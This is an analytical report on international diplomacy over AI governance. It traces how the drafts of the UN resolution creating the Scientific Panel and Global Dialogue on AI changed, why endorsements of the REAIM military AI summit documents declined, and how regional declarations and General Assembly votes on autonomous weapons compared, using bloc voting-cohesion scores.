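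The first revision merged the committees into one panel of forty. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* describes an appointment committee of twenty people. The Secretary-General would have chosen half of them, and a new intergovernmental body, the Plenary on AI, would have elected the other half from states' nominees. This plenary resembled the one the G77 had asked for, but it would not have run the panel's research.

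The second revision, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), dropped both the plenary and the appointment committee. The Secretary-General would issue an open call and recommend forty people for the Assembly to appoint. CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* notes that the leadership posts were also no longer tied to the regional groups. The co-facilitators kept a simpler rule that one co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one.

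From then on, states argued about smaller safeguards. The third revision required "balanced geographic representation" and allowed no more than two members of the same nationality. The fourth applied that limit to members with the same affiliation instead, and dropped the reference to governments' nominations. The adopted resolution includes both limits and restores the reference to nominations. Restoring it fits the G77's demands, since the group listed "meaningful participation in nomination processes" among its core priorities at adoption.

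The G77 lost the government-run panel but kept several ways for governments to influence who sat on it. The EU got more of what it wanted on independence. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest, which the second revision had only encouraged, and the panel's reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". That phrase prevents the experts from telling governments what to do, which may have reassured both groups.

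### Military AI, the chairs and the money

The exclusion of military AI became stricter with each draft. In the second revision, the co-facilitators described the Compact as covering the non-military domain. In the third, they applied the limit to the resolution, and in the fourth they extended it to "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue". The final resolution keeps this wording. The drafts do not show who asked for this wording, but it avoided interfering with disarmament negotiations and probably made the panel more acceptable to governments that guard information about their armed forces.

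The drawback is that the panel cannot study military AI, even though it shares much of its technology with civilian AI. In practice, speakers are held to this limit less strictly. Tanner and colleagues report that Guterres repeated his call for controls on autonomous weapons when he opened the Dialogue.

The first revision of the text would have required the Dialogue's co-chairs to consult states and other participants on their summary. The second revision dropped that requirement and let the co-chairs choose the main topics and draft the summary themselves, as does the adopted text. Few delegations may have paid much attention to the change in June 2025, but it left the first co-chairs free to decide what went into their summary a year later.

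The G77 won a change on funding that is unusually easy to trace, though it places very little burden on donors. In March 2025 the group asked that states be told how the two bodies were funded, "in full transparency". The second revision invited voluntary contributions without that condition. The third required donors' contributions to be "made public in the interest of full transparency", and those words stayed in the final text.

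Capacity-building followed the same pattern. The second revision listed it on the Dialogue's agenda only as "capacity gaps". The third added access to AI applications and skills in high-performance computing for developing countries, along with a separate item on open-source software and open models. These are topics for discussion and don't require anyone to supply computers.

A related paragraph became longer but weaker between the third and fourth revisions. In the third, the Assembly "decides" that the panel and the Dialogue "shall contribute" to the UN's work on capacity-building. In the fourth, it "stresses" that they "will contribute" and encourages UN agencies to take account of them. "Decides" and "shall" are normally the firmer words in a UN resolution, and a paragraph's opening verb often matters more than the length of what follows. It is therefore hard to accept the view in CADE's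 *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* that the change strengthens the text.

### One paragraph in five versions

States disagreed longest over paragraph 8, which covered what the Dialogue should lead to. The G77 wanted the Dialogue to produce policy recommendations, shared governance frameworks and mechanisms for cooperation. The table shows how the planned outcome changed, and its entry for the first revision relies on CADE's summary.

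| Version | Planned result | Who leads the talks |
|---|---|---|
| First revision, 15 May 2025 | A declaration for the General Assembly to adopt | Co-chairs of a Dialogue held in New York |
| Second revision, 4 June | "a substantive chapter on AI governance" in the Compact review | Not specified |
| Third revision, 24 June | "a Resolution on AI governance to be adopted prior to" the review | New co-facilitators |
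| Fourth revision, 17 July | "a declaration reflecting common understandings on priority areas" | Co-facilitators of the Compact review |
| Adopted text, 26 August | "common understandings on priority areas" | Co-chairs of the second Dialogue |

The final text does not adopt any one group's wording in full. "Common understandings" first appeared in the fourth revision, where it described the content of a declaration. The final text keeps the common understandings but drops the declaration, and it replaces "negotiations" with "consultations". This outcome favoured governments that did not want a new political document, since a one-page list could satisfy the paragraph.

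The G77 kept the requirements that the consultations be intergovernmental and that states try to "agree". The fourth revision would have let companies and campaigners endorse the declaration alongside governments, but under the final text they only contribute views. This suits the G77 better than it suits the EU, because the G77 had argued since February for governments to lead policy discussions.

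The paragraph means that the 2027 co-chairs, unlike their predecessors, will have to seek agreement among states as well as write a summary. The resolution schedules the Compact review for the Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027, although Tanner and colleagues place it alongside the Dialogue in May. Groups may therefore have some months after the Dialogue to bargain over the common understandings. A group that brings three or four short sentences will be in a much better position than one that brings another general speech.

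### The vote on the panel

The Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote on 26 August 2025, although the United States could have demanded one. At the same meeting, the United States called a vote on a routine text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and was the only country to vote against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

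Less than six months later, the United States objected to the panel itself. When the General Assembly considered the Secretary-General's forty nominees in February 2026, the US delegate requested a recorded vote and called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The Assembly appointed the nominees by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained.

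Ukraine supported the panel in principle but had "serious reservations" about the expert Russia had nominated, who it said had links to Russian institutions and managed a leading state-owned bank. It could not vote against that expert alone because the Assembly voted on the whole list. Voting on a single list protects a regional balance that could be lost if states removed candidates one by one, but it also makes it harder to pursue a legitimate objection to one candidate.

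In the debate, countries again spoke for groups. Uruguay spoke for the G77 and regretted that anyone had called a vote, although Paraguay and Tunisia both belong to the group. Cyprus welcomed the panel on behalf of the EU and 15 other countries, including Ukraine. Few states opposed the panel, but 72 of the UN's 193 members did not take part in the vote, so the lopsided result does not show that nearly all members actively supported it.

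### Did bargaining in groups help?

Working in groups probably made agreement on the panel and the Dialogue easier. The G77 and the EU together account for about four-fifths of the UN's members, so once both could accept a sentence, the co-facilitators had far fewer governments left to persuade. Both groups also compromised. The G77 gave up its government-run plenary and its separate track for states, and the EU accepted governments' nominations for a panel it wanted to be independent. There is no similar negotiation without groups for comparison, but 193 states arguing individually over twelve paragraphs are unlikely to have finished sooner.

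Groups can also stop a text. In July 2024 the G77 and the EU were among those that broke the silence procedure on the Compact. Camelli and de Mooij warn that a debate about technological sovereignty in the Dialogue could "harden blocs", and the G77's statements give that worry some support. The group accepted a Dialogue in which governments and others meet together, but in January 2026 it was again pressing for states to have the central role. It had compromised on the wording without changing its position, and the same argument is likely to return in 2027.

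Group bargaining thins a text, but only to some extent. The zero draft had 23 numbered paragraphs, the second revision 11 and the adopted resolution 12. Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), written after the second revision, raised serious concerns about whether the new bodies would fulfil their promise on human rights and transparency. A week later, the third revision restored some detail and tightened the rules on conflicts of interest. Much of what the co-facilitators had removed was organisational structure, such as the second committee, and the panel is probably better without it.

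The more damaging losses came where one group wanted an obligation and others did not. States could design a scientific panel together because every group expected to gain something from it. On money and the result of the Dialogue, one side's gain was more clearly the other's loss, so the co-facilitators could get agreement only on much weaker wording.

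## From regional consultations to the military AI summit documents

The military AI summit documents include many of the concerns officials raised at the regional consultations that preceded them, usually in softer wording. The consultations did much less to win endorsements. After the first round, 61 governments endorsed the Blueprint for Action in Seoul in 2024. After the second, only 45 have endorsed the Pathways to Action from A Coruña in 2026. The Call to Action, from the first REAIM summit in The Hague in 2023, is a useful baseline because it came before both rounds.

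### Drafting for endorsement

The host of a REAIM summit also drafts the outcome document and decides which comments to use. Delegations hold no formal readings of the text, and nobody can call a vote. Governments that dislike the text can decline to endorse it, so the host has to guess how many endorsers each disputed passage would gain or lose. UN co-facilitators make similar guesses but are supposed to be neutral, whereas the host government of a summit has its own armed forces and military policy.

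Missing a deadline also has a different effect here, because a ministry that doesn't reply is treated as not endorsing the text, whereas under a UN silence procedure it would be treated as accepting it. An understaffed government can therefore appear to support one document and doubt another without having studied either.

South Korea made some effort to reach such governments in 2024, beyond the online consultations on its draft. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Briefing Held for Diplomatic Corps in Korea* (2024) describes a meeting about 40 days before the summit at which officials updated diplomats from around 90 countries on the preparations. Foreign Minister Cho Tae-yul later praised the Blueprint as a collective achievement, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024). Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* explains that in A Coruña,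 ministers were due to finalise the document on the summit's second day, before a closing session announced who had endorsed it. This schedule left little time for governments that still needed approval from home.

Anyone can compare the successive drafts for the UN's scientific panel, but an outsider studying REAIM mostly has to compare Afina's accounts of the consultations with the final documents. That comparison shows where they match but not why.

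### The 2024 consultations and the Seoul Blueprint

Afina found that states across regions broadly agreed on six subjects in the 2024 consultations: the opportunities of military AI, compliance with law and ethics, the role of humans, the involvement of companies and other outsiders, regional dialogue, and capacity-building. The table compares these subjects, and several more specific requests, with the 20 points of the Blueprint (REAIM, 2024).

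| Raised in the 2024 consultations | Result | Treatment in the Blueprint |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunities of military AI | Taken up | Lists benefits such as precision and support for peacekeeping |
| Compliance with international law and ethics | Taken up | Includes human rights law and "regional instruments" |
| Human responsibility | Taken up | Responsibility "can never be transferred to machines" |
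| A role for companies, researchers and campaigners | Taken up | Invites them to regular exchanges |
| Regional dialogue | Taken up | Endorsers commit to continuing it |
| Keeping AI away from armed groups | Taken up | Asks for controls against "irresponsible actors" |
| Capacity-building | Softened | A commitment to cooperate, with no money or programme |
| Putting principles into practice | Softened | A commitment to discuss possible measures |
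| Clear roles for the various forums | Softened | Forums should be "complementary", but no division of work |
| Computing power, and whether different states' systems work together | Absent | |
| The boundary between military and police uses | Absent | |
| Companies' responsibility when their systems fail | Absent | |
| Openness about AI in operations by major powers in smaller states | Absent | |

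Broad subjects were much more likely than specific requests to make it from the regional consultations into the summit documents. The last request in the table, for a transparency standard, came from the experience of small Caribbean states, which accept help from larger countries against organised crime. The larger countries often use AI in these operations, and the smaller ones may learn little about how they use it. The standard would have placed a new burden on the larger countries, whose endorsement a summit host most wants.

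Where states disagreed, the drafters chose words both sides could accept. Some governments in the consultations wanted a new treaty on military AI, and others thought existing law was enough. Endorsers of the Blueprint commit to discussing "international normative frameworks", which could mean a treaty or something much weaker.

Several of the matches are weak evidence that the consultations had any influence, because South Korea could have copied the same ideas from the 2023 Call to Action. That document, published by REAIM (2023), opens by presenting military AI as a source of both great opportunities and unforeseen risks. Courthouse News reports that its 25 points also covered human responsibility, the sharing of good practice and national frameworks.

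Two other passages in the Blueprint are more likely to reflect the consultations. The reference to "regional instruments" fits African participants' emphasis on the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights. The Blueprint also recognises that regions have different security concerns and are at different stages of adopting AI, which is close to one of Afina's main findings. However, a well-informed drafter in Seoul could have written both passages without the Nairobi consultation.

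The most disputed passage had a weaker basis in the consultations. In the Blueprint's fifth point, endorsers call it "especially crucial" to keep humans in control of all actions that inform and carry out decisions to use nuclear weapons. Nuclear risks were not among the six areas of agreement. Some African states gave them priority, while others thought them less relevant to the continent. Afina records no view on nuclear risks from the June meeting in Santiago, where officials had not yet seen the passage and may not have thought to object to it. Several Latin American and Caribbean governments later cited it as a reason for not endorsing the document.

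China objected too, mainly because of the nuclear language, according to Just Security. Yet later in 2024 the Chinese and US leaders publicly agreed that humans, not AI, should decide on the use of nuclear weapons, as RSIS points out. China may therefore have objected to the wording or the forum more than to the principle.

### The 2025 consultations and the Pathways to Action

By 2025 many participants were tired of principles and wanted practical guidance. REAIM's Pathways to Action has 28 paragraphs, including separate recommendations for national measures, international measures and work with industry. The table compares the document with the main requests Afina recorded.

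| Raised in the 2025 consultations | Result | Treatment in the Pathways to Action |
|---|---|---|
| Practical steps | Taken up | Training, testing, audit trails and risk assessments |
| Language on decision-support software | Taken up | It should "support, not replace" human judgement |
| Measures to build trust between states | Taken up | Voluntary exchanges, visits and crisis communication |
| Closer work with industry | Taken up | Four paragraphs, one of them on user interfaces |
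| A clearly responsible office in each government | Taken up | Suggests a "Chief Responsible AI Officer or equivalent" |
| Risks from much more advanced AI | Taken up | Warns that it may outpace methods of testing |
| When a human must decide in an attack | Softened | Human involvement should be "appropriate" |
| Advice for states that buy AI abroad | Softened | Testing requirements in procurement, but nothing on suppliers' liability |
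| The gap between richer and poorer states | Softened | Recognises "existing asymmetries", with no promise of equipment |
| Keeping AI away from armed groups | Softened | Mentions only their tampering with data |
| REAIM's relationship with the UN | Softened | REAIM should "complement and reinforce" other initiatives |
| Nuclear escalation | Absent | Refers to escalation only in general |
| Training data that reflect local conditions | Absent | |
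| A long-term strategy and single contact point for REAIM | Absent | |

Some of these matches are unusually specific. During the tabletop exercise, participants discussed how screen design affects a commander's decision and voted on the importance of digital forensics for investigating incidents. Both subjects appear in the Pathways. Standard diplomatic language could more easily explain a shared general reference to international law than shared details like these.

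But Spain had another obvious source in the September 2025 recommendations of the Global Commission on REAIM, an expert body that the Netherlands set up after the first summit. In the Pathways, endorsers take note of the Commission's report by name and adopt its phrase "responsible by design". The Pathways never mention the regional consultations, although the Blueprint had at least acknowledged the summit's "relevant regional events".

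RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) finds that even the Commission saw only two of its five core recommendations included in the Pathways. The three left out were a binding agreement on human control over nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue and a central network of experts. RSIS thinks states were wary of paying for new institutions, which may also explain why the participants' request for a REAIM contact point was not taken up.

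The 2026 Pathways is weaker on armed groups than its predecessor, the Blueprint. African participants had welcomed the earlier documents' attention to the danger that such groups would acquire military AI, and this was still among their main worries in 2025. Yet the Pathways has no equivalent of the Blueprint's passage on keeping harmful systems from people who would misuse them, which makes this the clearest case of a region losing a provision it already had.

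Spain also dropped the nuclear passage. States with nuclear weapons had their own reasons to want it removed, so the Latin American and Caribbean objections may not explain the decision. RSIS notes that all of these states voted against or abstained on a 2025 UN resolution about AI in nuclear command systems. Mexico had introduced that resolution, so at least one Latin American government was willing to discuss the subject in a setting and in words it preferred. Participants from other regions wanted REAIM to do more on nuclear risks, which they called "low hanging fruit". Given this contradictory advice, Spain may have found it easiest to leave the subject out.

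### Who endorsed

| Summit | Governments attending | Endorsements | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | About 80 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | 96 | 61 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, 2026 | 85 | 45 | No | No |

The 2023 attendance figure comes from the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023* (2023), which counts government representatives. The Seoul attendance figure comes from Lee's *South Korea summit announces ‘blueprint’ for using AI in the military*. The number of endorsers at Seoul comes from Daum's *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024), which attributes it to the South Korean foreign ministry.

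The number of governments supporting the 2026 declaration has grown since the summit. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters report, put it at 35 of the 85 present on the final day. RSIS counted 40 three weeks later, and the undated list in Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has 45 names. The fairest comparison uses the totals announced at the time of each summit. By that measure, support fell from nearly two-thirds of the governments attending in Seoul to about two-fifths in A Coruña.

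Russia did not take part, and India, Israel, Brazil and South Africa are also missing from Spain's list. Of the states with nuclear weapons, only France, Pakistan and the United Kingdom endorsed the document.

Five regional consultations did not produce support in every region. Twenty-nine of the 45 endorsers are European countries or Canada, not counting Armenia, Georgia and Türkiye. Only four are African (Ghana, Kenya, Morocco and Senegal) and only three are Latin American (Chile, Ecuador and Panama). In January 2025, RSIS wanted more ASEAN members to join Singapore, Brunei and the Philippines in endorsing the Blueprint. A year later, Singapore and the Philippines were the only ASEAN members to endorse its successor.

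Governments that helped to host a consultation were much more likely to endorse. France, Kenya, Pakistan and South Korea hosted meetings in their regions in 2025, and all four endorsed. Of the five regional co-hosts from 2024, only Costa Rica is missing from the 2026 list. This does not prove that hosting persuades governments to endorse, because those that already like an initiative are more willing to host its meetings. But difficulty finding a co-host in a region is probably an early warning that endorsements there will be hard to get.

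### Why governments stayed out

Some of the reasons officials gave in the 2025 consultations concerned the content of the first two documents. Several Latin American and Caribbean states, whose region is a nuclear-weapon-free zone, feared that the Blueprint's passage on nuclear weapons could legitimise the existence of these weapons, even though the Blueprint refers to "the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons". They also wanted more emphasis on preventing harm. Many European and North American officials, by contrast, liked the documents' approach to risk.

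Other participants thought the documents neglected the gap between countries that develop AI and those that buy it. Some worried that, because the texts were not binding, states would carry them out unevenly. Governments with advanced military AI had endorsed the same general promises as governments with none.

Many obstacles did not involve disagreement. Some governments had no national policy on military AI and did not want to endorse an international text before settling their own position. Others had no ministry clearly responsible for the subject, had received rival invitations, had first seen the Blueprint at the summit, or had lost track of the subject when officials changed jobs.

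Better organisation would solve some of these problems, but a host cannot give a government a military AI policy in a few weeks. Participants also recognised that more consultation may bring a host more comments than it can reconcile.

Afina argues that governments that refused to endorse the Blueprint did not necessarily lack political will, since many of them kept attending the consultations. The point is fair, especially for governments held back by paperwork. But attending takes a few days of an official's time and commits the government to nothing, so it is better evidence of interest than of agreement.

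### Effects on national policy

The consultations may have influenced national policy more than they influenced which states endorsed the summit documents. African participants reported steady progress in writing, reviewing and carrying out national strategies that cover military AI. Many of these strategies appeared in 2024 and 2025, and participants credited the 2024 consultations with raising awareness and prompting work on them. Officials elsewhere described new guidelines for their armed forces. Some had also used REAIM's work in legal reviews, in which a government checks whether a new weapon would be lawful.

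This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from people telling the organisers of a meeting that an earlier meeting had been useful. The African Union's continental AI strategy may also explain the national strategies. In 2024 many African governments that were drafting strategies on AI in security and defence were waiting for the continental strategy so that they could build it into their own. The Union adopted it that summer, just before the national strategies began to appear. The consultations probably helped to get defence ministries involved, but nobody can say how many of the strategies would have appeared anyway.

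A national strategy could in turn lead to an endorsement. Governments that already had a position on military AI said this had made it easier to support the Call to Action or the Blueprint. The 2026 list only modestly supports this idea. Participants mentioned AI strategies from eight countries, some of them general rather than specifically military. Of the eight, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines endorsed the Pathways, while Azerbaijan, Egypt, India, Kazakhstan and Viet Nam did not.

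### Why support fell in 2026

Late circulation was probably not the main reason support was so much lower in 2026. The complaints about it concern the 2024 Blueprint, which had the most endorsers of any of the summit documents. Slow clearance does help explain why ten governments joined only after the A Coruña summit had closed.

The United States had helped drive the first two summits, but in October 2025 it voted against a UN resolution on military AI that it had previously supported, warning of "centralized control over a critical technology". In January 2026 its new military AI strategy rejected "utopian idealism", as Just Security reports. Several people at the A Coruña summit told Reuters that uncertainty about transatlantic relations had made some countries hesitant to sign. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, agree that governments unsure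 of their future relations with Washington find it hard to endorse principles it might oppose.

Spain's list partly fits this explanation. Five EU members are missing from it: Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Slovakia. All five are on NATO's eastern flank, where governments have strong reasons to avoid irritating Washington. But Finland, Norway and Romania endorsed the text, and so did Ukraine, which needs American goodwill more than any of them. Australia, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom also endorsed it without the United States, their most powerful ally.

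China's absence is harder to attribute to the text. Spain had removed the passage that Beijing had mainly objected to in 2024, but China still did not join. It sent a delegation led by Li Chijiang, a foreign ministry arms control official, who promoted China's own idea of "human-centered military artificial intelligence", according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. The deletion seems to have won few endorsements in Latin America either, although the region's complaint about prevention remained.

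The more demanding content probably also reduced support. Afina, who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. The Pathways places no greater formal demands on governments than the Blueprint did, since both documents only "invite" states and others to act. But a government without a military AI policy may hesitate to endorse a text that mentions audit trails, rules of engagement and chains of command.

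This is awkward for a host, because participants had asked for practical content, though not unanimously. Some wanted the 2026 document to stay fairly general, while others thought only a detailed text would help them at home. Officials who attend consultations also tend to be specialists, while those who later clear an endorsement may be lawyers and ministers who are less keen on detail. A host could put the principles in a short document for endorsement and the practical guidance in an annex that nobody has to sign.

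RSIS adds that the organisers had planned the summit for the second half of 2025 and lost momentum because of the delay. The loss of momentum is plausible but almost impossible to test. The American reversal is the best-supported explanation, though the available accounts do not show how many endorsements were lost because of it.

### REAIM's place beside the UN

The remaining explanation is that governments would rather discuss military AI at the UN. In the 2024 consultations, some states valued talks outside the UN for their flexibility, while others feared that such talks would undermine the UN's work. By 2025, a significant number of states in several regions doubted that a forum outside the UN could host discussions between governments in the long run. They pointed out that the UN has clear rules of procedure and lets every member take part in negotiating a text. They also worried that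 talks elsewhere could shape their international commitments. Some governments also had too few diplomats to follow talks both inside and outside the UN.

The UN had meanwhile become a more realistic alternative. The General Assembly put military AI on its agenda in 2024 and asked the Secretary-General for a report. In it, he recommended a dedicated process open to all states. A second resolution in 2025 scheduled three days of informal exchanges in Geneva for June 2026.

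RSIS calls it "misleading" to blame this UN track for the fall in endorsements, because the Netherlands and South Korea also sponsored both resolutions. Their sponsorship shows that REAIM's founders did not see the UN track as a rival, but a ministry with one official for the whole subject may have seen it differently. A preference for the UN cannot explain the American decision, however, because the United States opposed the UN resolution too.

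REAIM still benefits from its mix of companies, researchers, defence officials and diplomats. Horowitz and Kahn see the series as a bridge between UN talks, which often focus on restrictions, and armed forces already adopting AI. They want middle powers to continue the series even if the United States and China take little part, and to take over some of the training and assistance that a separate American initiative used to provide. Just Security suggests a permanent dialogue that continues between summits.

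Many participants in the consultations would accept a division of labour in which states negotiate at the UN and REAIM helps them put principles into practice. RSIS reached a similar conclusion in February 2026 and thought a fourth summit, which then had no announced host, might need to move away from outcome documents altogether. If the organisers drop these documents, future regional consultations will have no summit text to influence. The consultations could instead help governments write their own military AI policies, which African participants reported as the main benefit of the first round.

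## Regional declarations and the autonomous weapons talks

The regional meetings on autonomous weapons had a narrower purpose than the military AI consultations. Campaigners and sympathetic governments used them to try to persuade as many states as possible to call for a treaty in writing. Four took place in the fourteen months from February 2023. They clearly influenced the UN debate, but in November 2026 the members of the CCW still could not agree to negotiate a treaty.

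### Four meetings in fourteen months

| Meeting | Who adopted the text | What it asks for | Type of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belén, Costa Rica, 23–24 February 2023 | 33 Latin American and Caribbean states | Urgent negotiation of a legally binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations | Joint text |
| Port of Spain, Trinidad and Tobago, 5–6 September 2023 | Members of CARICOM | Urgent pursuit of a legally binding instrument | Joint text |
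| Manila, Philippines, 13–14 December 2023 | Nobody; the Philippines wrote it as chair | No joint request; it records participants' views | Chair's summary |
| Freetown, Sierra Leone, 17–18 April 2024 | Member states of ECOWAS, the West African regional organisation | A legally binding instrument to regulate autonomous weapons | Joint text |

The Belén Communiqué, which set the pattern for regional declarations, called for "prohibitions and regulations". This is shorthand for a two-part treaty that would ban systems nobody can control well enough and limit how armed forces use the rest. The communiqué also called for "meaningful human control" over the use of force, a phrase that most supporters of a treaty have adopted and most opponents consider too vague.

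The Port of Spain declaration recorded Caribbean governments' concern about armed groups. It also gave them a text from an organisation with a secretariat and regular ministerial meetings, whereas the Belén signatories have no common institution to follow up what they agreed. The declaration added no new countries to the treaty's supporters, because all 14 CARICOM members with a UN seat belong to the region that had already agreed the Belén text.

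The Manila meeting covered the Indo-Pacific, which has no organisation of its own and includes governments with opposing views. Six weeks earlier, India had voted against the first UN resolution on autonomous weapons, and China had abstained. A joint text for the whole region would have had to satisfy both or leave them out. A chair's summary avoided this problem, but it does not commit any government in the region.

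In Freetown, West African governments treated autonomous weapons mainly as a matter of regional peace and security. ECOWAS had 15 members at the time, but Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger had announced in January 2024 that they were leaving. Even if all 15 count as supporters, the three joint texts cover at most 48 states, about a quarter of the UN's members. Some states are covered by both the Belén and Port of Spain declarations, which is easy to miss when campaigners list them one after another.

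### The General Assembly's resolutions

Austria led the first General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in autumn 2023. Its preamble mentions the conferences in Costa Rica and Trinidad and Tobago as important contributions, which is the most direct evidence that delegates in New York took the regional meetings into account.

The First Committee votes on each resolution first, and the full Assembly votes some weeks later. The table gives yes votes, no votes and abstentions, in that order. The committee results for the second and third years come from Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The final result for 2025 comes from the UN library's record of the General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

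| Year | First Committee | Full Assembly | Main step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | The Secretary-General collects views and writes a report |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Talks in New York, open to all states |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | CCW members should finish the elements of an instrument, with a view to negotiations |

In October 2026 the committee approved a fourth resolution with 163 votes in favour.

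Support has barely changed in four years. It was already close to its maximum in 2023, before the Manila and Freetown meetings, so those meetings cannot have added many yes votes. The differences between the two votes in a single year are larger than most of the differences between years, and attendance explains much of that. In 2023 the yes votes fell by twelve at the second vote, which the full Assembly held three days before Christmas. In 2024 they rose by five, from 161 to 166. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* reports that the additional yes votes came from Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada. These states had presumably missed the first vote. The rise mostly reflects attendance rather than growing support for a treaty.

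The wording offers slightly better evidence of regional influence. The 2025 text lists possible consequences of autonomous weapons, including an arms race, miscalculation and "proliferation, including to unauthorized recipients and non-State actors". The reference to non-State actors matches the Caribbean governments' concern about armed groups. But African governments raised the same danger in the military AI consultations, and any competent drafter would have thought of it.

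The 2024 decision to hold talks in New York probably mattered more to the small states behind the regional texts than any single phrase did. More than 60 UN members, including several Caribbean states, are not party to the CCW, so they have no vote in Geneva on a treaty they have publicly asked for. They could speak on equal terms with other states in New York, although participants had no mandate to negotiate there.

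Voting for these resolutions is also a much weaker commitment than signing the Belén Communiqué. A government can vote to request a report, or even to encourage the CCW's experts to finish their work, without wanting that work to produce a binding treaty.

### Did the signatories vote together?

One way to check whether a regional text changes behaviour is to see whether the states behind it vote as a group. Political scientists who study party discipline in the European Parliament use an agreement index for this. If Y, N and A are the numbers of yes votes, no votes and abstentions within a group, and M is the largest of the three, the index is

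(M − ½(Y + N + A − M)) / (Y + N + A)

The formula takes the size of the largest camp, subtracts half a point for each member outside it and divides by the number of members voting. A unanimous group scores 1, a group split evenly between yes and no scores 0.25, and a group split evenly between yes, no and abstention scores 0. A hypothetical group with 30 yes votes, 1 no and 2 abstentions has three members outside the largest camp, so its score is (30 − 1.5) / 33, or 0.86.

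The First Committee's vote of November 2023 is a convenient test because the United Nations published the names of the 13 states that voted against the resolution or abstained. Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against it. China, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates abstained. Another 16 UN members did not vote. The scores below count those 16 as yes votes, so most of the scores are slightly too high.

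| Group, as of November 2023 | Members with a vote | Voted no | Abstained | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARICOM | 14 | | | 1.00 |
| Latin American and Caribbean Group | 33 | | | 1.00 |
| European Union | 27 | | | 1.00 |
| ASEAN | 10 | | | 1.00 |
| African Group | 54 | Mali, Niger | | 0.94 |
| G77 and China | 133 | India, Mali, Niger | China, Iran, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Syria, UAE | 0.90 |
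| ECOWAS | 15 | Mali, Niger | | 0.80 |
| League of Arab States | 21 | | Saudi Arabia, Syria, UAE | 0.79 |
| Asia-Pacific Group | 55 | India | China, Iran, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye, UAE | 0.78 |
| BRICS | 5 | India, Russia | China | 0.10 |

No signatory of the Belén or Port of Spain texts departed from the common position. The texts deserve little credit for this, however, because the European Union and ASEAN were just as united without adopting anything comparable. On the same assumption about absences, the whole UN membership scores 0.90, so a group's unity is informative only if its score is clearly higher. The G77's score is not, which means its members were no closer to one another on this question than to the rest of the world.

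The lower scores are more informative. BRICS leaders issue joint declarations every year, yet the five members at the time split almost as evenly as five states can. The Asia-Pacific result helps explain why the Manila meeting ended without a joint text. For ECOWAS, the vote shows where West African governments stood five months before Freetown. ECOWAS later became more united on the subject, partly because the two members that opposed the resolution were about to announce their departure.

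Regions that vote together on autonomous weapons can still divide over less popular resolutions on related subjects. The United Nations reported that Mexico's 2025 resolution on AI in nuclear command systems passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Argentina voted against it, despite its region's long record on nuclear disarmament, and France was the only EU member to vote no. A region's unity on one resolution is therefore not a reliable guide to its unity on the next.

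#### What absences do to the score

The index leaves out members that do not vote, which can raise or lower the score. If five of the 13 ECOWAS members not on the UN's list had been absent in 2023, the group's result would have been eight votes to two, and its score would have dropped from 0.80 to 0.70 even though no member had changed position. If Mali and Niger had been absent instead, ECOWAS would have scored the maximum of 1. Governments that disagree with their group often prefer missing a vote to opposing the group openly, so the index tends to score groups too high when their members avoid open disagreement.

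The effect is much smaller in large groups. Even if all 16 states that did not vote had been African, the African Group's score would fall only from 0.94 to 0.92. For a group as small as CARICOM, it is better to publish the score alongside the number of members that voted.

A delegation that missed a vote can have its intended vote noted later, though this does not change the official tally. After each session the UN secretariat publishes these "voting intentions" with the co-sponsors and results, in documents such as the UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025). The disarmament group Reaching Critical Will sets the committee and Assembly results side by side, including votes on single paragraphs. The paragraph votes are also worth checking, because a group can agree on a text while disagreeing about one of its paragraphs. States took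 11 separate votes on parts of the 2023 resolution before they voted on the whole.

The UN library's entry for the 2025 resolution lists Russia and China among the additional sponsors. This is almost certainly wrong, since Russia had opposed the earlier resolutions.

### The road to the Review Conference

Members of the CCW hold a review conference every five years, and the seventh was the obvious occasion to decide on a treaty. In 2023 they told a group of government experts to "consider and formulate" the elements of an instrument by consensus, leaving open whether it would be binding. From 2024 the group's Dutch chair developed these elements in a "rolling text", a draft revised from session to session.

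In September 2025 Brazil delivered a joint statement in which 42 countries called the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), more than 70 states took that view a year later. The coalition was cross-regional and formed around a particular draft. It told the chair which text its members were ready to work from, which is more useful to someone organising a negotiation than a regional declaration that the signatories want a treaty.

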